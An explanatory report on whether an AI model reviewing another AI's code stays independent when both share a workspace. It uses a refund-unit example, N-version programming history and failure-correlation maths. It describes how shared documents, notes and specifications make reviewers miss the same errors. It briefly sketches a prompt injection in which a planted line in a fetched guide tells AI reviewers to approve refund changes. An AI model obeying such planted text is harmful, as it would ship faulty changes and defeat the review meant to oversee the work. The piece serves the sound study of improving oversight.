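# Does AI review of AI work stay independent when both share a workspace?

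## What author and reviewer share, and what independence means

In AI review of AI work, one AI model checks what another has written, or is about to do, before it takes effect. The practice is most advanced in software, where coding models now produce more changes than people can read. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that OpenAI's code reviewer handles more than 100,000 proposed code changes from outside the company each day. The reviewer is the same underlying model as the company's coding agent. In this report, the author is the model or agent that produces the work, and the reviewer is the one that checks it. The two often share a workspace, which is everything stored where both can read it, including code, documents, tests, instructions, notes and text fetched from the web.

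This kind of review can fail even when both models are capable. False information in the workspace can lead the author into a mistake and then lead the reviewer to approve it. The value of the review therefore depends on what the two models share, and whoever sets up the review controls much of that.

### A refund that passes review

Suppose an online shop's database stores money in whole cents, so a $49.99 order is recorded as 4999. The shop's software team works from a repository, which holds its code and documents and their history. One page in the repository still lists the unit as dollars, because nobody updated it when the database changed from dollars to cents.

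The shop now wants to send its refunds through a new payment company, whose interface expects cents, and it gives the job to a coding agent. A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it look through a repository, change code, run tests and open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge changes into the main code. Colleagues or other software comment on the pull request and approve it or send it back. The agent finds the page on units, takes the stored amount to be in dollars and multiplies it by 100. It also writes a test that checks that an order of 49.99 produces a refund of 4999 cents, and the test passes.

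The reviewer checks whether the pull request should multiply the refund amount by 100. That depends on the unit, which it looks up on the same page the author used. The page says the amount is in dollars, so multiplying by 100 to get cents looks right, and the test passes. The reviewer approves the change. But the amount was already in cents, so the next customer who returns a $49.99 pair of headphones is refunded $4,999.

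Both models reasoned correctly from the page. The page is a common cause, a single fault that makes both author and reviewer fail. More checking of the same kind would not have helped, because a reviewer that looked up every unit in the documentation would only have been more confident in the wrong answer.

### What a model has in front of it

A language model's answer depends on its weights, which are set by training, and on its context, which is the text it has been given when it answers. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes the context of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The context starts with Anthropic's system prompt, followed by a message where the software has inserted the user's and the project's standing instructions, and then the task. The code is added only later, in pieces, as tool output each time the agent opens a file.

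An instruction file in the workspace, with a name such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, contains the project's standing instructions for how AI agents should behave there. According to the AGENTS.md website, the format is like a README for agents, and more than 60,000 open-source projects use it. The sample file on the site gives commands for installing and testing a program and a few style rules. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, sampled 1,000 repositories that had received pull requests from coding agents and found at least one instruction file in 66.2% of the more popular half and 50.2% of the rest.

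Models learn in training to put instructions from their maker and the user first, and to treat text that a tool returns as information without authority. This is meant to protect against prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material a model reads and the model treats it as an instruction. Suppose the shop's agent fetches a setup guide for the new payment service, and a stranger has added a line telling AI reviewers to approve any change to refunds. That line reaches the models the same way as the wrong page on units, but someone put it there deliberately to influence the review.

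This ranking causes problems when the code changes and the instruction file does not, because the agent still treats the outdated line as an instruction and the current code only as tool output. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and all the existing code followed another, then had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI add a feature to each. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices, although Claude Code followed it less than half the time for two kinds of choice, one of which involved money. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) reports a stronger effect across ten such conflicts, including whether to represent amounts of money as whole cents or floating-point numbers. The better form appeared in every decision when a written standard asked for it, in a third of decisions when there was no standard, and in none when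 an outdated standard asked for the worse form.

So it would be quite ordinary, though not certain, for an author to trust the page on units. Both experiments concern conventions for how new code should look, and a claim about what a database contains is easier to check than a convention. Neither experiment included a reviewer.

It is harder to say how often such pages go wrong. Treude and Baltes's *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) ran an automatic checker over the files that 356 public repositories keep for their AI tools, and flagged references to code that no longer exists in 23.0% of the repositories. That figure is rough. One author inspected 50 of the flagged references and judged only 32 of them out of date, which suggests the figure is too high, but the checker also ignores any reference added after a file's first version, which lowers it. The checker looks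 only for names that have disappeared, so it would miss an error such as a wrong unit.

An outdated instruction also tends to remain in the file after the author's session ends. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three outdated instructions from active repositories and had two models fix 22 small bugs with each instruction left as it was, corrected, or deleted. The agents' behavior depended on whether the task led them to the outdated line. They ran an outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs, but never went to an outdated code location that their bugs did not require. They mostly found a workaround within a few steps. No agent repaired the file, so a later reviewer would have found the same outdated line.

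### What the two models can have in common

In the shop a single page did the damage. Author and reviewer can share a good deal more than that:

- The model itself. Two sessions of one model have the same gaps in what they know. If the author overlooks that the Japanese yen has no cents, and multiplies yen by 100 as well, a reviewer with the same gap will overlook it too.
- The specification, which is the statement of what the work is supposed to do. If the request asks for a refund of "the order total" and the shop meant the total less shipping, both models hold the code to the wrong standard.
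- The author's account of its work: the description on the pull request, the comments in the code, sometimes the whole conversation in which the author wrote it.
- Files and instructions in the workspace, such as the page on units, the instruction file and the author's own test.
- Outside text, such as the payment company's guide, whether each model fetches it or one of them saves a copy for the other.
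- Saved notes, in which an agent records what it has learned about a project for later sessions.

The author's account deserves some suspicion even when nothing in the documents is wrong. A description such as "converts dollars to cents" tells the reviewer what the code does before the reviewer has read it. A fresh-session review, which takes place in a new conversation, removes the author's conversation but leaves the description and the comments. Test results are also part of the author's account. In one of the repositories that Mehtiyev and colleagues studied, the tests had moved to another folder, and the documented command found none to run. Because the agents passed its output through a second program that trimmed it, the computer reported success. With the outdated command in place, one model's first check of the fix ran no tests in 19 of 40 runs. The agents usually noticed and tried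 again, but one that stopped there would have written "tests pass" in the description.

A reviewer can also learn of a problem from the author's account. In Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code mentioned the conflict between file and code in its closing message in 79 of 80 runs, although it mostly followed the file. It is therefore not obvious whether a reviewer is better off with or without the author's account.

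Saved notes are easy to overlook, since nobody has to open them. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes a store of facts about a repository that GitHub's coding agent and code reviewer both write to and read from. In March, *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (GitHub, 2026) announced that the store would be on for individual subscribers unless they opted out. As a safeguard, each note cites the lines that support it, and an agent has to check those lines before relying on the note. In a trial, GitHub planted false notes that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent places, and the agents caught them every time. A note that gives the shop's unit as dollars and cites the page on units is a harder case, because the citation is real and supports the note. GitHub's own example of a useful note cites a documentation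 page alongside two code files.

The workspace can still contain the evidence needed to catch an error. Checking the shop's orders table, which had 4999 beside an order that cost $49.99, would have settled the matter. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using an AI model to annotate them. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error was on record before the failure. In 88% of those, no agent acted on it. These systems were working on general tasks, and few resembled a pull request with a reviewer, but as in the shop, the evidence was available and nothing directed anyone to it.

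### Three senses of independence

People who call a review independent can mean quite different things by the word.

Two checks are statistically independent if learning that one missed an error does not change the odds that the other missed it. Establishing this requires counting the errors each check misses, because an organisation chart or a configuration file cannot show it.

A reviewer is informationally independent of the author on a given point when it judges that point from different evidence than the author used. A reviewer that looks at the orders table is informationally independent about units, even if it shares everything else with the author.

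Organisational independence is about who is in charge, and it has the longest history in engineering. NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) takes its definition of independent verification and validation from an international vocabulary of software engineering: work done by an organisation that is technically, managerially and financially independent of the developers. According to *SWE-141*, an entry in NASA's software handbook, this means that the checkers took no part in the development, answer to a separate chain of command and have a budget that the developers do not control. Otherwise, a manager with a deadline could cut the checkers' budget or narrow what they may examine. An AI reviewer is open to the same pressure if the team it checks writes its prompt and decides which of its comments may block a change.

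Suppose the shop now follows the rules and sets up an assurance department, with its own head and budget, to run the reviewer. The payments team, which runs the author, cannot edit the reviewer's prompt. The reviewer opens the repository, finds the page on units, and approves the refund. The reviewer has complete organisational independence but no informational independence on the one point that matters, so the two models will fail together on every error that comes from that page.

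The technical part of the definition comes nearest to preventing this. National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, from a study of the Space Shuttle's software, requires the checking team to form its own understanding of the problem, without influence from the developers. The team should also use its own tools, or test any shared ones separately in case they hide errors. A page that both author and reviewer consult is effectively a shared tool, so by this rule someone should test it. The same chapter places "embedded" checkers, who report to the developers' own managers and use the developers' checklists and procedures, at the bottom of its scale, as barely independent. A reviewer that loads the author's instruction file is in much the same position, even if a different department pays for it. If the reviewer is a second session of the same model, it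 is also worse off than a human colleague, who may remember events the workspace doesn't record, such as a change to the database.

A reviewer can also have different evidence from the author without being organisationally independent. One engineer with one budget can run both models and let the reviewer read ten rows of the orders table, which is enough to catch the error. Different evidence doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will catch it, though. If the reviewer consults a company wiki entry that somebody copied from the page on units, the two sources are really one. Two sessions of a model can also read different files and still make the same mistake about the yen.

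Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, divides AI review along other lines: whether the reviewer sees the conversation that produced the work, whether it has reviewed the work before, whether it ranks below the author, and whether it is a different model. These are things that someone setting up a review can actually switch, which makes the scheme useful. But a reviewer could satisfy all four conditions and still approve the refund, because none of them concerns the files that both models read. (Song also tries giving the reviewer nothing except the work itself. That would keep the wrong page away from it, and the orders table too.)

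### The arithmetic

The miss rate of a check is the share of real errors that it lets through. For a review, the figure that matters is the conditional miss rate: the reviewer's miss rate on the errors this author actually makes. With it, the share of changes that go out wrong is a simple product:

errors that ship = P(author errs) × conditional miss rate

Suppose the author gets 10% of its changes wrong and the reviewer misses 20% of other people's errors. Multiplying the two suggests that 2% of changes ship with an error. But if the reviewer misses 60% of this author's errors, 6% of changes ship with an error, three times as many.

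The miss rate can rise from 20% to 60% without the reviewer being any worse. Suppose half of the author's errors come from material that misleads both models. The reviewer misses all of those and 20% of the others, which makes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. A test on errors from another source can therefore make a reviewer look better than it is. A common way to measure a miss rate is to insert planted errors, which are known errors used to see whether a check finds them. If they are not the kind of error that the workspace produces, the test gives a miss rate of 20% instead of 60%.

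Many teams add another check, such as a second reviewer or a set of tests. An error then ships only if both let it through, which is a joint miss. Write p1 and p2 for the two miss rates on this author's errors. If the failures are unrelated, the chance of a joint miss is p1·p2. If they are related, there is a second term:

P(joint miss) = p1·p2 + φ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

Here φ is the failure correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how far two checks fail on the same cases, with 0 meaning no association. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no variables, which is the covariance of the two failures, P(joint miss) − p1·p2, divided by the product of their standard deviations, the square root in the formula. Rearranging this definition gives the formula. The formula applies to any pair of checks. It also applies to pairs of programs in N-version programming, an older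 technique in which several programs are written separately from one specification and vote on the output.

When both miss rates are 20%, the square root is 0.16, which gives the results below. The last column uses the same assumption as before, that the author errs in 10% of changes.

| φ | Joint miss, as a share of the author's errors | Changes that ship with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.4% |
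| 0.25 | 8% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 20% | 2.0% |

At φ = 1 the second check adds nothing, because it misses exactly what the first one missed. The two checks' miss rates limit which values of φ are possible. Two checks that each miss 20% cannot have a φ below −0.25, because the rate at which both miss would have to be negative, and two checks with unequal miss rates cannot have a φ of 1.

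Song reports counts that let us calculate φ for an actual experiment, which planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and scripts. In one run, a fresh session of the model that wrote the pieces found 56 of the errors, and a model from another developer found 64. There were 65 errors that neither found. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have jointly missed about 54, and the formula gives a φ of roughly 0.31. This estimate comes from a single pair of runs, scored by an automatic matching program that nobody checked by hand. Some errors are also hard for any reader, and those alone push φ above zero, so the correlation need not all come from something the two reviewers share.

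A common cause also limits how much extra reviewers can help, which a single φ doesn't show. Suppose two reviewers each miss 200 of 1,000 errors. Of these errors, 100 come from pages like the one on units, which mislead both reviewers every time, and the reviewers' failures on the other 900 are unrelated. Each reviewer then misses 100 of the 900, and both miss about 11 of the same ones. In total, both miss about 111 of the 1,000 errors, or 11%, compared with 4% if all their failures were unrelated. A third reviewer that reads the same pages lowers the rate to 10.1%. Adding more such reviewers can't bring it below 10%, but a single check of the orders table removes the refund error.

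## What a shared specification does to separately written programs

N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978, was meant to catch errors by having several teams write the same program. The teams work from the same specification without talking to each other, and a small voting program passes on the answer that most of their programs give. If one team out of three makes a mistake, the other two outvote it.

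Suppose each of three programs fails on one input in a thousand. The vote goes wrong when at least two fail on the same input. If their failures are unrelated, the chance of that is 3p² − 2p³, where p is the failure rate of a single program. For p = 0.001, this is about three in a million, and with five programs it would be about one in a hundred million. On this reasoning, a few ordinary programs could make up a very reliable system.

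By the mid-1980s, the idea was in use. Pairs of programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and the railway signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if the two programs disagreed. Someone proposed buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists. But multiplying the programs' failure probabilities is valid only if their failures are unrelated, and nobody had designed an experiment to test that.

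### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986) ran that experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program took up to 100 radar points, checked 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Its full output was 241 true-or-false values, and a single wrong value counted as a failure.

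The students were not allowed to discuss the project. They all received the same specification, 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs, and a function that compared decimal numbers to limited precision, so that tiny rounding differences would not look like disagreements. A program entered the experiment once it had passed 200 random tests. Each program got a different set of tests, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program they had good reason to trust.

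Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Yet at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been unrelated, this would have happened on about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Every common fault in the preliminary analysis turned up at both universities, so being taught together doesn't explain the shared failures.

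About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and these common faults were mostly subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles where they should have compared the angles. In exact arithmetic that makes no difference, but at limited precision it gives wrong answers in borderline cases. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Knight and Leveson thought the students had misunderstood the same geometry and numerical analysis. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already cleared of ambiguities.

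Avizienis and three of his former students objected strongly that the programming process was casual, the testing was inadequate, and the program was too small to leave room for diversity. They also said that their own experiments at UCLA had come out differently. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers each point. Their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in the only UCLA experiment with a published rate for single programs, though its inputs may have been unusually hard. The later UCLA experiment counted how many faults were identical, but different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input, which makes a vote less reliable too. That experiment's specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ.

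The best part of the reply is a replication by a NASA-led group that included one of the critics. The group tested 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and also had to reject independence. This seems to me to settle the narrow question, though all of these experiments used students and small programs.

In *Review of Software Design Diversity*, Bishop (1995) raises the more technical worry that failures in the launch problem can coincide even when the underlying errors are unrelated. The problem combines many conditions with a logical OR, so an error in one condition can stay hidden unless the others happen to be false. The same inputs therefore expose hidden errors in every program. Bishop suspects that the launch problem is something of a worst case in this respect. NASA's programs had little of this masking, but near-identical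 faults still limited the benefit of voting. A vote among three programs cut the failure rate only by a factor of about four compared with a single program.

In other experiments, the specification caused a much larger share of the faults. Bishop describes one on a reactor protection system in which 12 of 104 faults came from the specification, as did 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testing had removed most of the ordinary coding mistakes but few of the specification faults. In another experiment, experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote a similar system. Comparing their programs revealed seven faults, all caused by something missing or ambiguous in the requirements. The teams didn't always misread the text in the same way, though. Five of the seven faults occurred in only one program, where a vote among the programs could catch them.

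An obvious alternative is to give each team its own specification. One UCLA experiment used three, each in a different notation, but Knight and Leveson point out that one person wrote them all. Separate specifications also introduce the risk that they describe slightly different programs.

### Why programs written apart fail together

Even a perfect specification would not make the failures independent. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) proved this with a short argument a few months before Knight and Leveson first presented their results.

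Imagine all the programmers who might take on a job. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of them whose program would fail on x. It is a measure of how difficult that input is. Now pick two programmers at random, separately, and let them work without any contact. On a given input x, the chance that both programs fail is θ(x) × θ(x). To get the overall chance, average this over all the inputs that the programs will meet:

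P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E is the average over inputs, and the second step follows from the definition of variance. If the programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be E[θ]². Variance can't be negative, so the true probability is never lower than that, and it is equal only if every input is equally difficult. The argument doesn't require the programmers to share a teacher, a textbook or a particular mistake. If the first program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the second program is more likely to fail on it too.

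The effect can be large. Suppose 90% of inputs are easy, with θ = 0.01, and 10% are hard, with θ = 0.5. Then:

- A single program fails on 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.9% of inputs.
- Independence predicts that two programs fail together on 0.059², or about 0.35%.
- They actually fail together on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5%, about seven times as often.

The second program fails on 5.9% of all inputs but on 43% of those where the first one fails. The failure correlation φ from the previous section is Var(θ) divided by E[θ](1 − E[θ]), which here is 0.39.

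A vote among more programs loses reliability in the same way. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case in which a single program fails on two inputs in 10,000 and a few inputs are much harder than the rest. If failures were independent, a vote among five programs would cut the failure rate by more than five orders of magnitude. With the uneven difficulty, it cuts the rate by about two. Getting the rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent.

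Voting makes failure more likely than relying on a single program when more than half of all programmers would get an input wrong. At θ = 0.6, for example, a vote among three programs fails 65% of the time. If every programmer trusts a document that is wrong, θ is close to 1 for every input the error affects, and adding more programs will not help.

The formula describes an average over many possible pairs, and any particular pair may do better. It also assumes that both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption and let the programs come from different methods of development. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and the same averaging gives:

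P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be zero or negative. It is negative when the inputs that are hard under one method tend to be easy under the other. If the numbers are the same as before but the second method has trouble with a different tenth of the inputs, the two programs fail together on only 0.11% of inputs, less than a third of the rate expected if they failed independently.

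Bishop reports a follow-up to the three-country experiment that measured how often pairs of individual faults caused failures together. Some pairs did so far less often than chance would predict, because one program always produced a 1 when it went wrong and the other always produced a 0, so they could never both be wrong about the same value. This happened by luck. To get a negative covariance on purpose, one would have to know in advance what is difficult for each method.

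### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Running an agent 27 times is cheaper than recruiting 27 programmers, so in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the launch experiment with five agent products, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They combined these with 23 models and had each combination write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, which made 69 configurations.

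The agents could differ in model, tools and programming language, but all started with the same material: the 1986 specification word for word, 15 sample inputs and outputs, the function for comparing numbers, and a short instruction on formats and on what to deliver. The instruction suggested no algorithm and gave no code outline.

Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Most of the other 21 produced no answers because the agent delivered no usable program or the program crashed immediately. Of the 48 that passed, 27 never failed on the million test inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

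Switching to a different agent product did little to reduce the overlap in failures. Ron and colleagues calculated φ for every pair of programs in which both failed at least once. Among pairs from different products, 87 of 158 had a φ of exactly 1, meaning that both programs failed on the same inputs and no others, compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same product. Ron and colleagues conclude that a new combination of agent, model and language doesn't amount to a different method in Littlewood and Miller's sense.

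Most of this appears to come from a single mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so a program needs to find the smallest circle that contains them. Many of the programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle can be much larger than the smallest one that contains them. The published totals match exactly if 18 programs failed on the same 419 inputs and one other pair failed together on ten more.

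Ron and colleagues say that most of the errors go back to weaknesses in the specification, but their analysis supports this only in part. The requirement about the circle is clear enough, and the agents got the geometry wrong. Ron and colleagues did find a real ambiguity in two other conditions, where a programmer can measure an angle in either of two ways. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not under the limited precision of the comparison function. This is very close to the trouble with cosines in 1986, which Knight and Leveson attributed to the students' weak numerical analysis. In both experiments, the problem arose through a function that everyone had received to prevent false disagreements.

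Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from the 48 programs, 17,296 in all. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three on 131. In 68% of the groups the vote never failed, but a group that contained two of the 18 programs with the common fault still failed on all 419 inputs. One very poor program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average, so much of the improvement comes from outvoting it. That is still useful to a team that can't tell in advance which of its programs is the poor one.

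The students' programs had gained from voting too. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) reanalysed the 1986 data in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* and found that a vote among three programs cut the average failure rate 19-fold. If the programs had failed independently, the cut would have been about 600-fold, based on the failure rates that Knight and Leveson list. In the NASA data, the gain ranged from about 2-fold to 64-fold depending on the operating conditions. It tended to be smaller where the programs were more reliable, while the 1986 data suggested the opposite. We therefore can't assume that voting will become either more or less worthwhile as programs improve.

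A single geometry problem is a narrow basis for conclusions about coding agents. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 problems from programming contests. Twelve models attempted each one five times in each of five programming languages and under three styles of prompt, which were a plain request, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a request for an unconventional solution. The study excluded the roughly 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. It ran the rest through around 30 further tests per problem, about two thirds of them edge cases such as the largest permitted input.

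Nogueira and colleagues count a program as reliable on a problem only if it passes every test. They then compare the gain from voting with the gain that independent failures would have brought:

effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of its members)

If independence would have raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.95, but the vote reached only 0.91, the effectiveness would be 0.03 / 0.07, or 0.43. The actual results were similar. Single programs had an average reliability of 0.88, groups of three reached 0.90 and groups of five reached 0.91. The effectiveness was 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five, so both achieved about the same share of the gain that independence would have given.

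It mattered a good deal whether the programs came from one model or several:

| What all programs in the group share | Effectiveness, groups of three | Effectiveness, groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| The same programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| The same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| No restriction | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Asking for an unconventional solution barely changed which tests a program failed. Some combinations of models did much better than the average, and the best pair reached 0.59 in groups of three and 0.69 in groups of five. But no combination was more reliable than the best model alone. GPT-OSS scored 0.98 by itself and 0.97 with GPT-4.1-mini. A team with one clearly superior model may gain nothing from letting weaker ones vote.

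Contest problems have precise statements and one correct behavior, so ambiguity can explain little of this. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs from 15 of the problems and found the same wrong ideas repeatedly. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them had the same error: they used totals, such as the size of a grid, without accounting for how the values were arranged on it. Counting shared failures would have made these programs look more diverse than they were. Failures also coincided more on edge cases than on ordinary inputs.

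Part of the shortfall is the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described. The baseline treats all tests of the same program as equally difficult. Because they aren't, some failures would coincide even if the models had nothing in common. The exact figures will date quickly, since the twelve models did not include the largest of their time and current models would solve many more of these problems. The stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, but two programs from the same strong model still tended to fail on the same tests, and this pattern may last longer than the figures.

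In both the human and the AI experiments, programs written separately from one specification failed together much more often than they would by chance, but a vote among them was still better, on average, than one program picked at random.

### From a second program to a reviewer

None of these experiments included a reviewer. An AI reviewer resembles a second program in that it works from the author's specification, and it is often the same model as the author. But it decides whether to accept a finished answer, whereas a second program has to produce its own.

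This could make the reviewer's job easier. A reviewer can reject the faulty circle code by finding one flat triangle for which the code gives the wrong result, without writing the other 14 conditions or even the correct formula. The reviewer can also concentrate on the parts that look difficult, which a program running on random inputs cannot do.

Reading the author's code could also make the reviewer's job harder. The voter detects a disagreement between two programs by comparing their outputs, which takes no knowledge of geometry. The signals at Gothenburg turned red on any disagreement, so an error could get through only if both programs gave the same wrong answer. A reviewer that only reads the code has no second answer to compare it with, and has to notice that something is wrong with the author's formula already in front of it. The students in 1986 had to think of comparing cosines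 themselves, whereas a reviewer of their code would see the idea written out and would miss the error if it found the idea plausible.

The mathematics carries over with a small change. Let θ(x) now be the chance that the author gets task x wrong, and let m(x) be the chance that the reviewer accepts a wrong answer to that task. If nothing except the task links the two, the share of tasks that end in an accepted error is:

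P(error ships) = E[θ × m] = E[θ] × E[m] + Cov(θ, m)

This is Littlewood and Miller's formula, applied to an author making an error and a reviewer overlooking it instead of to two methods of development. The covariance is positive if the author tends to err on the same tasks where the reviewer tends to overlook errors. In the earlier example, the author gets 1% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones wrong. If the reviewer misses 10% of errors in easy tasks and 60% in hard ones, its average miss rate over all tasks is 15%. But most of the author's errors are in the hard tasks, so the reviewer's conditional miss rate is 52%.

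If the reviewer found different tasks difficult, the covariance could in principle be negative, and review would then do better than independence predicts. We can't determine the sign of the covariance from the N-version experiments, because they measured how often two programs fail, not how often a reader overlooks a failure.

Studies of separately written programs also contain some evidence about people who check. Knight and Leveson's reply cites a study of eight programs in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. They suggest that people who write tests are prone to the same errors as people who write programs. Bishop gives an example from the three-country experiment. Its final programs agreed with each other and with the acceptance test, and everyone took them to be perfect, but the test was incorrect and had caused them all to share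 a fault. Writing a test is closer to a reviewer's job than writing a second program is, because the tester has to decide what the right answer is.

In one respect, the old experiments favored independence more than most AI review does, because the students never saw each other's work. The agents in the 2026 repetition also each wrote their program from scratch. A reviewer in a shared workspace usually reads the author's code, and often the author's tests and description of the change. Each of these can make the reviewer's failures coincide with the author's more often than the difficulty of the task alone would.

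A team can remove some of these links by turning the reviewer into a second author. In back-to-back testing, the reviewer writes its own version from the specification before seeing the author's, and a script runs both on many inputs and reports where they differ. This method found 31 of 33 faults in a rerun of the three-country experiment and 18 of 27 in the launch programs, where more laborious methods found the same number. The 27-program experiment and its repetition show that it is likely to miss mistakes that the problem itself leads programmers to make. If both versions of a launch program used the wrong circle, for example, their results would match and the script would report no difference.

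A second version also cannot reveal that the specification is wrong. Bishop warns that heavy reliance on diverse programs may produce only "high conformity to the wrong specification". If the shop asks for a refund of "the order total", a reviewer that writes its own program from that request will refund the shipping too, which the shop never intended, and the two programs will agree on every order. To find the error, the reviewer would need another source for what the shop wanted, such as its published refund policy or a few refunds its staff had worked out by hand.

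## Choosing the reviewer model

When an AI writes a team's code, the team can have the same model review it in a second session, as OpenAI does, or use a different model. The different model can come from the same developer or a rival, and it can be stronger or weaker than the author. A second session of the same model is the easiest to arrange because it needs no new contract and doesn't send the code to another company.

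Choosing a different reviewer model would not have corrected the page on units, because a model from any developer would have read there that the shop stores dollars. The choice matters for mistakes that start in the author model, such as treating the yen as if it had cents. The ideal reviewer for these is good at finding errors in general and the ones this author tends to make, but a team may not find one model that does both.

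### How often different models make the same mistake

Models from different developers can make related mistakes, so not every capable outside model will do as a reviewer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 350 models, mostly with multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they measured how often both picked the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so random wrong picks would match a third of the time. On the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, 349 models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

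Some of this agreement would occur without shared training, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But it also depended on which company made the models and how accurate they were. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, when both models were wrong, two from the same company gave the same wrong answer 7 percentage points more often than two from different companies, and sharing a base architecture added another 8 points. On HELM, sharing a company added only 2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often.

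A different brand does not guarantee a different model. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, picked the same wrong option on 99.9% of the HELM questions that both missed. They knew of no announced connection between the two models.

Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because accurate models agree mostly by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. It compares the agreement between two models with the agreement that unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach:

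CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

CAPA measures how much more two models agree than unrelated models with the same accuracy would, and it is zero when they agree no more than that. Suppose two models agree on 88% of a set of questions with four options each. If both are right 90% of the time, unrelated models would both be right on 81% of the questions and pick the same wrong option on another 0.3%, so CAPA is (0.88 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or 0.36. If both are right only half the time, unrelated models would agree on 33% of the questions, and the same 88% agreement gives a CAPA of 0.82. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it distinguishes a confident answer from a near guess.

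Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. CAPA rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise.

Those models are old, but newer ones also tend to fail on the same questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a failure correlation φ of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model, and of 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. Whether the models shared a developer mattered much less. In a pool of 15 models, φ averaged 0.53 between models from the same developer and 0.46 between models from different developers on one set of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set. Most of the benefit seems to come from using a different model, even one from the same developer.

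These are correlations between answers, whereas a reviewer judges an answer that already exists. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) comes closer to review by testing models as judges. Each judge read two responses to a request and picked the better one. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different developers, picked correctly 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had an average φ of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. If two judges each err in 8% of cases, a φ of 0.56 means that both err in 4.8%. So when one of these judges is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time.

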